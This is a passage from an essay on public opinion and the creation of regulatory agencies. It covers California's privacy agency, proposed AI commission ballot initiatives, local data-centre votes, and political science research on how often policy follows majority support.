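Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a privacy initiative in 2018. He withdrew it when the legislature agreed to pass a privacy law, which it did just before the ballot deadline. The next year companies pressed for amendments to weaken the law, and Mactaggart wrote a second initiative, Proposition 24. He provided nearly all of the several million dollars its campaign spent. The organised opposition had very little money, and the large technology companies mostly stayed out of the campaign. Voters passed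 Proposition 24 in November 2020 with 56% of the vote.

Proposition 24 created the California Privacy Protection Agency, which can write rules, audit companies, demand records and impose fines. It passes the four tests for a dedicated regulator. The measure appropriates $10 million a year for the agency, with increases for inflation. California's legislature normally cannot change a law that voters have passed unless the law allows it. Proposition 24 allows amendments by an ordinary majority, but only if they further its purpose, so a court could strike down a law meant to cripple the agency.

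The agency's board has less protection than its basic budget. The governor, the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative houses choose the five board members and can remove them at will. A governor who disliked the agency's work could replace two of them but could not easily cut the basic budget.

Congress tried to protect the CFPB in a similar way by funding it through the Federal Reserve instead of the annual budget. The Trump administration has nevertheless cancelled many of the bureau's consumer protections and tried to eliminate it, according to the Center for Responsible Lending. In a July 2026 poll for that group and another advocate of the bureau, about four in five likely voters supported the CFPB. Lake, Mermin and colleagues (2026), in *New Polling Shows Broad, Bipartisan Support for Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, call the support widespread and intense, but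 it has not stopped the attacks.

California's privacy agency started slowly. A business group's lawsuit delayed enforcement of the agency's first rules until an appeals court ruled for the agency in 2024. In 2025 the agency fined Honda $632,500 and the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million. In January 2026 it opened a website where Californians can use a single request to tell all registered data brokers to delete their information.

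The agency also regulates some AI. Its rules on automated decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, took effect in January 2026, and companies have until 2027 to comply with most of them. Early drafts were much broader, but the board narrowed them in 2025 after companies and Governor Newsom objected to the cost. The agency's secure budget did not protect it from political pressure over what its rules should cover.

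### What a vote on a long measure shows

Proposition 24 ran to 52 pages, and probably few voters read them. The short description on the ballot began with new rights for consumers, such as correcting personal information and limiting its use. It then mentioned the new agency in one sentence and estimated the cost to the state at $10 million or more a year. Voters had to accept or reject the rights and the agency together.

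The agency alone would have lacked a majority if everyone who voted no opposed it and about one in nine yes voters wanted the rights but not the agency. But some privacy campaigners urged a no vote because they thought the measure's rules were too weak, and they might have welcomed an agency. The result shows that a majority would accept a privacy agency, and its cost, as part of a package they liked, but it is unclear whether they would have asked for one.

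The vote on Proposition 20 is better evidence, because the measure centered on permits from the new commissions and opponents had the money to attack them. Both votes had real effects, whereas someone who answers a survey risks nothing. Legislators in 1978 behaved differently once a yes vote began to matter, and people might likewise vote differently from how they answer surveys.

### AI on the ballot

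Two initiatives filed in California in late 2025 would have created an AI regulator. The Sacramento Bee (2025) reported that Alexander Oldham, a resident of Point Richmond, submitted both. One would have founded a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. According to the California Attorney General's summary, *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026), large AI companies would have had to submit safety plans covering loss of human control and job losses, and to notify the commission before expanding a system's capabilities.

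The companies would have paid for the commission through fees, annual assessments and penalties, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office. Executives could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for some wilful conduct, two to six years in prison. These terms are harsher than those in most of the bills before Congress.

Oldham's other initiative would have set up a commission in the state's justice department to oversee AI companies organised as nonprofits or public benefit corporations. One of the proposed commissions would have had the power to revoke a nonprofit's conversion into a company (Johnson, 2026), which would have mattered to OpenAI.

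Neither measure reached the ballot in November 2026. An initiative needed 546,651 valid signatures, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. Oldham could begin collecting them on 4 February, and the state advised campaigns to submit signatures by 17 April if officials were to check only a sample. Meeting that date meant collecting about 7,600 valid signatures a day for 72 days. Campaigns usually pay people to collect signatures. At an assumed $10 each, the minimum would have cost about $5.5 million, which Mactaggart could afford but most citizens could not.

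Better-funded sponsors wanted narrower laws. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, filed an initiative on chatbots and minors. OpenAI filed a rival one, and the sponsors merged their proposals in January 2026. The failure of the two commissions is weak evidence about public opinion because voters never got to decide on them.

Voters did decide on data centres. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts 41 local measures in ten states on 3 November, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40. Other counts are slightly higher. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters refused to require public hearings before large industrial projects. Citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), which also reports a campaign group's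 claim that the industry and its allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. If that is even roughly right, spending that can intimidate legislators is less effective when local voters decide directly.

Many of the measures only capped data centres' electricity use, often at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a period such as 180 days, although The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) is headed with the claim that all ten states voted to ban data centres. Two Ohio towns, Urbana and Hubbard, passed outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, as Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports. A Kansas measure banned the data centres that use the most water for ten years. Only another public vote can lift that ban, which is stronger protection than Proposition 24 gave the privacy agency.

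The towns that voted were not typical, because measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) reports a statewide Ohio poll in which 55% opposed data centres in their own communities, about 20 points below the share who voted for the two bans.

Bans, caps and pauses also need no new regulator, because local officials already decide what people may build. A town's voters can refuse a data centre and will notice its effect on their electricity bills, but they can't keep out a dangerous model by refusing a building permit.

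## What studies of many policies and many agencies find

Unless they can pass a ballot measure, majorities have to rely on legislators to enact the policies they support. Political scientists have measured how often legislators do so by comparing polls on many policies with what governments did. In the United States, even proposals with 80% support fail more often than they pass. Research on why governments create agencies has developed separately, and most of it uses no polling data.

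### How often majorities get a change they want

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, collected 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a change in federal policy. They checked whether the government made the change within four years. It did so about 43% of the time when 80% of the public wanted the change, and about 30% of the time when a narrow majority did.

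By this method, the AI agency that 55% favoured in the Monmouth poll will count as adopted if Congress creates it by January 2027, and the one that 74% favoured in the first Maryland survey will count if Congress creates it by February 2028. Most changes in the collection came within two years of the poll, and both proposals have already passed that point. The rates are only a rough guide, because they average over many kinds of policy, from tax cuts to school spending, and founding an agency may be harder than changing a tax rate.

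Gilens and Page made a stronger claim, that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy. They estimated support for policy changes among average citizens, meaning people in the middle of the income distribution, and among the affluent, at the 90th percentile. They also recorded the positions of powerful interest groups. Average citizens' support predicted adoption when considered alone, with a coefficient of 0.64, but the coefficient fell to 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and interest groups. The coefficient for the affluent fell only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.76. A change that one in five affluent people favoured had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for one that four in five favoured. With the other factors held constant, the chance stayed near 30% whatever average citizens thought. All three factors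 explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes.

Critics first objected to the word "affluent". Gilens and Page used the household at the 90th percentile, with an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, as a stand-in for the truly rich. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn about that much. Such a couple would be unlikely to dominate American politics. Enns, a political scientist at Cornell, is also affiliated with the polling firm Verasight, and pollsters have some interest in showing that public opinion matters.

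Affluent and middle-income people also agree most of the time. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, re-examined the same data and found 185 cases in which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The middle-income group won 87 and the affluent 98, a difference that could easily be chance, according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, also found that the two groups won about equally often when they disagreed. The Institute for Free Speech, which campaigns against limits on political spending, has publicised both papers.

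Enns's main objection is statistical. Because the groups agree so often, Gilens had earlier tried to separate their influence by looking only at policies where their support differed by more than 10 points. Enns shows that this can hide the poorer group's influence. The numbers below are invented, and each row stands for the same number of policies.

| | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Share adopted |
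|---|---|---|---|
| Policies the affluent like more | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| Policies the affluent like more | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| Policies the affluent like less | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Policies the affluent like less | 70% | 50% | 35% |

Within each kind of policy, adoption rises by 10 points when support among the poor rises by 20. But if we combine all four rows, the share adopted is 35% at every level of support among the poor, so their views seem not to matter. The combined share still rises from 25% to 45% as support among the affluent rises. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

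But the same numbers also fit a government that listens only to the affluent and is more likely to adopt a policy the more they support it. In that case, the poor get more of what they want within each kind of policy only because their support rises along with that of the affluent. Enns accepts that Gilens's data cannot be used to tell whose preferences count for more. In a May 2026 exchange on his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much, since proposals still did better when the affluent liked them more than others did. Enns replied that policymakers could hardly be tracking the gap between income groups, so something else must explain the pattern, though he does not yet know what.

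For an AI regulator, the 43% figure matters more than the dispute over whose opinions influence policy, because it is a simple count that does not depend on any model. Enns also finds that policy still follows the preferences of the public as a whole after allowing for interest groups. Higher support therefore seems to improve a proposal's chances without making success likely.

### Agreement without influence

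Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), compared 39 policies with public opinion in each American state. Because national polls rarely include enough people from small states, Lax and Phillips combined polls with census data to estimate what each state's residents thought. They found that a policy was more likely to be in force where more people wanted it, but that state policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

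Public opinion can have a large effect on a policy even when most states with a majority in favour lack it. This would happen if, for example, raising support from 60% to 80% raised the share of states with the policy from 20% to 45%. Congruence, the rate at which policy matches majority opinion, is therefore a poor measure of influence, and it can overstate influence as well as understate it. If a government ignored the public and adopted 30 of every 100 proposals at random, and majorities favoured 60 of the 100, it would adopt about 18 of those 60 and reject about 28 of the other 40. Its decisions would match majority opinion about 46% of the time.

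European governments' policies seem to match public opinion more often. *The opinion‐policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions* (Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov, 2018) compared 20 policies in 31 countries, using surveys from 1998 to 2013, and found that 63% of national policies matched the majority's view. Differences between countries were mostly unsystematic and much smaller than differences between issues. Every country's policy on sending soldiers to Afghanistan matched opinion, but only 7% of countries had the law their citizens wanted on warning labels for alcohol. Electoral systems and federalism made no clear difference. The predicted share of policies matching opinion was 69% in countries with one parliamentary chamber and 57% in those with two, probably because a second chamber can block a popular law.

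Rasmussen and colleagues would have excluded a question about a new AI regulator, because they left out questions about future changes. They needed to know whether a policy was already in place when people were asked about it. Their 63% therefore includes many policies that people had lived with for years and may have come to accept. They also measured opinion and policy at the same time, so they could not tell whether governments had followed public opinion or shaped it. Gilens and Page used polls taken before the decisions, although a poll can itself be a response to a debate that legislators have started.

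Citing earlier studies, Matsusaka (2025) reports that specific policies match majority preferences about half the time. He also compares legislators' votes with referendum results in their own districts, which avoids relying on polls. He can do this because some states let citizens petition for a public vote on a law the legislature has passed. In his 2024 draft, which covers 32 laws in nine states, legislators sided with their district's majority in 66% of 4,094 votes. The sample includes only laws that passed and that opponents petitioned against, so it excludes any bill for a regulator that died in committee.

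### Salience and the advantage of doing nothing

Lax and Phillips found that policy followed opinion more closely on issues that attracted more attention. Rasmussen and colleagues found that policy in Europe was also more likely to match majority opinion on such issues, measuring attention by an issue's share of the *Financial Times*'s European coverage. One newspaper is a crude measure for 31 countries, and attention affected the link between the level of support and policy in only some versions of their analysis. Still, it is plausible that legislators learn from coverage what voters want, and voters learn what legislators did, so ignoring a majority becomes riskier.

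*Democratic deficit on salient issues* examined seven health and immigration policies in the American states from 2008 to 2014, as these issues drew more attention. The mismatch between public opinion and policy shrank somewhat. States were also more likely to change a policy to match opinion when the majority was large, which is encouraging for advocates of an AI agency with 80% support. But health care and immigration were among the main subjects of American politics in those years, and hardly anyone names AI when Gallup asks about the country's most important problem.

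Paul Burstein, a sociologist, has argued that most studies overstate the influence of public opinion because pollsters ask about issues that are already prominent. He drew a random sample of proposals before Congress and could find no polls on many of them. Gilens and Page also describe the policies they studied as relatively salient. If obscure proposals fare worse, the 43% figure is too high for a subject that voters rarely think about.

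New policies also need more approvals than existing ones. Suppose a bill needs approval from a House committee, the House, a Senate committee, the Senate and the president, and each is 80% likely to agree. If their decisions are independent, all five agree only 33% of the time. In practice they are not independent, since one party may control all five, but a single refusal still stops the bill. The same obstacles protect existing agencies, because abolishing one by law requires the same five approvals.

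Interest groups add to this advantage because they spend much of their effort on stopping things. Of the 1,357 proposals in Gilens and Page's data on which at least one group took a position, 55% were opposed by most of the groups involved and 36% were favoured by most of them. The predicted chance of adoption was 16% when five groups strongly opposed a proposal and none supported it, and 47% when groups strongly supported it. Gilens and Page counted groups on a logarithmic scale because they assumed that a second opponent matters more than an eleventh.

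Business groups had nearly twice the combined effect of mass-membership groups such as unions, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute. Individual groups of each kind were about equally influential. A safety organisation might therefore have as much influence on an AI bill as a company's lobby, but it would probably have fewer allies.

### What theories of agency creation predict

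James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, explained in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) why opposition to a regulator is often better organised than support. He looked at who gains from a law and who bears its costs. A safety regulator benefits everyone a little, but its costs fall on a few firms, which have a strong reason to fight it. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial" politics, and he expected such laws to pass only when a skilled advocate used a scandal or crisis to rouse an otherwise inattentive public. Where a few firms benefit and the public shares the cost, he expected the firms to get what they asked for.

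Wilson's evidence was a set of case studies by several scholars. His theory has been hard to test on a larger scale because researchers must decide which category a law belongs to before knowing whether it passed. The consumer advocate that Congress rejected in 1978 fits the prediction well, as does the consumer finance bureau that Congress created in 2010 after a crisis. The aviation agency had the airlines' support, so it belongs in a different category, but observers in 1957 could have disagreed about which one. An AI law can change category while Congress is drafting it, because a regulator alone imposes costs on developers, while a regulator combined with pre-emption of state laws also gives them something they want. Gilens and Page's results support the part of the theory about organised opposition, but they did not classify policies by who gains and who bears the costs.

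Terry Moe argues in "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure" (1989) that opponents who cannot stop an agency can still bargain over its structure, and have no reason to want it to work well. They ask for divided authority, slow procedures and easy appeals. Supporters also weaken the agency by writing detailed rules that limit what it can do, because they fear their opponents will control it after a future election. Moe therefore predicts weak agencies even where the public wanted strong ones. His evidence came from three American agencies of the early 1970s, for consumer products, workplace safety and the environment. For example, Congress gave workplace standards to the Labor Department, but gave appeals to a separate commission and research to another department.

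The time limits that the FRONTIER Act puts on orders to suspend a model look like the concessions to opponents that Moe describes. But they may also be sensible protection against a mistaken order, and it is hard to tell which they are without knowing who asked for them. Bargaining can also strengthen an agency. In 1974 a Senate committee gave the new nuclear regulator its own research staff after listening to critics of the industry. Moe's theory fits best when the agency's opponents are the ones with votes to trade.

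Statistical work on American agencies has tested a related idea, that Congress protects agencies from presidents it distrusts. In "Agencies by Presidential Design" (2002), William Howell and David Lewis examined 425 federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1995. Presidents had created many of them by executive action, and these were much less protected from presidential control than those Congress created. Presidents founded more agencies this way when Congress found it harder to legislate. Lewis extended the data to 1997 for a book on the politics of agency design.

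American AI policy since 2023 roughly fits this pattern. Congress could not agree on a law, and two presidents acted on their own, setting up bodies that their successors could rename or redirect. If the pattern holds, more such bodies will appear as long as Congress is deadlocked, and few will have a statutory basis. The research does not test whether the public wanted any of the 425 agencies. It also covers only agencies that were founded, so it can explain what form an agency took but not why Congress refused to create others.

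In "Up and Down with Ecology" (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that public attention to a problem tends to rise suddenly, often after a dramatic event, and to fall once people grow bored or realise how much a solution would cost. Governments create institutions while enthusiasm is high, and he thought these institutions almost always survive the loss of interest. In 1985 Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood compared Gallup's record of what Americans considered the most important problem with the dates on which the federal government founded and reorganised agencies. Their results broadly supported Downs, since the government tended to found and reorganise agencies most around the peak of attention or after it.

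Lewis found that about 62% of the federal agencies founded after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, which casts doubt on the idea that agencies almost always last, though his count covers far more than dedicated regulators. A change of president or of the majority in Congress increased the risk that an agency would end. An agency founded when public enthusiasm is high may therefore be most at risk a few years later, when its supporters have lost an election and few voters remember why it exists.

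Gallup's figures show no peak in public attention to AI of the kind Downs described. His theory would explain why majority support in polls has not led to an agency, and under it the best chance of creating one would come just after attention jumps. The theory gives no way to predict when attention will jump, or to recognise a peak before attention starts to fall.

In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland used news coverage and congressional testimony to test the effects of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. These disasters put problems on the agenda, but the effect depended on whether organised groups were ready to use them. Few people campaigned about hurricanes between storms, and Congress mostly discussed relief. Environmental groups had long pressed for stricter rules on oil when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, and Congress passed a new law the next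 year.

There is good evidence that disasters attract legislators' attention. Birkland studied that attention, but nobody seems to have tested across many disasters whether it leads to an agency. Polls taken after a disaster are also hard to interpret. If support for a regulator and the number of bills both rise in the same month, the disaster may have caused both, and we then learn little from the poll about what legislators would have done without the disaster. Researchers need polls from before the event to separate the effect of public support from that of the disaster, and for most technologies there are none. The AI polls since 2023 are an exception.

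### Why some countries found more regulators

"The Global Diffusion of Regulatory Agencies" (2011), by Jacint Jordana, David Levi-Faur and Xavier Fernández-i-Marín, covers the founding of regulatory agencies in 48 countries and 16 sectors from the 1920s onwards. They found that agencies spread through imitation. Governments were influenced by what other countries had done in the same sector and by whether they already had agencies in other sectors, and the strength of these influences changed as the model became more common.

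This design suits the question better than a list of existing agencies because it includes the combinations in which no agency exists. But the data don't distinguish between agencies that a legislature rejected, ones that a minister shelved and ones that nobody thought of. They also don't measure whether people wanted an agency. If the theory of imitation is right, Britain should be among the first to create an AI regulator, since it has regulators for most other things. It has not yet created one, and there are too few AI regulators abroad for it to copy.

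David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) gives public opinion a larger role. He compared European and American rules on health, safety and the environment and argued that American rules were generally stricter from about 1960 to 1990, and that European rules have often been stricter since. He attributed the reversal to changes in public alarm, in the views of leading politicians and in how officials assess uncertain risks. Republicans in America turned against new regulation, while European politicians of several parties came to accept it. The EU's AI Act fits this pattern.

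Vogel relied on prominent disputes, though, such as those over genetically modified food and chemicals. In 2005, James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues instead drew a random sample of 100 risks from a list of almost 3,000. They found little overall difference between Europe and America and only a modest shift towards greater European caution. The contrast on AI may therefore be real but not typical. Public opinion does not explain the contrast well either, since Americans and Britons in the surveys described earlier were more likely than continental Europeans to think AI was already doing harm.

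*The Government of Risk* (2001), by Christopher Hood, Henry Rothstein and Robert Baldwin, examines how Britain regulated nine kinds of risk, including pesticides, radon gas, road accidents and dangerous dogs. It compares market failures, public opinion and organised interests as explanations for the rules. No single explanation was enough. Organised interests generally explained more than public opinion did, and officials and professionals inside the system also shaped the rules. Nine cases in one country are too few to establish a general law, and the researchers had to use their own judgement to decide which explanation fitted each case. Few other studies compare public opinion and organised interests in this way for the regulation of risk, and none seems to have done so for AI.

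The regulation of dangerous dogs came closest to a direct response to public alarm. After a series of attacks that newspapers covered heavily, Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act in 1991. The Act banned certain breeds but created no regulator, leaving enforcement to the police, local councils and the courts.
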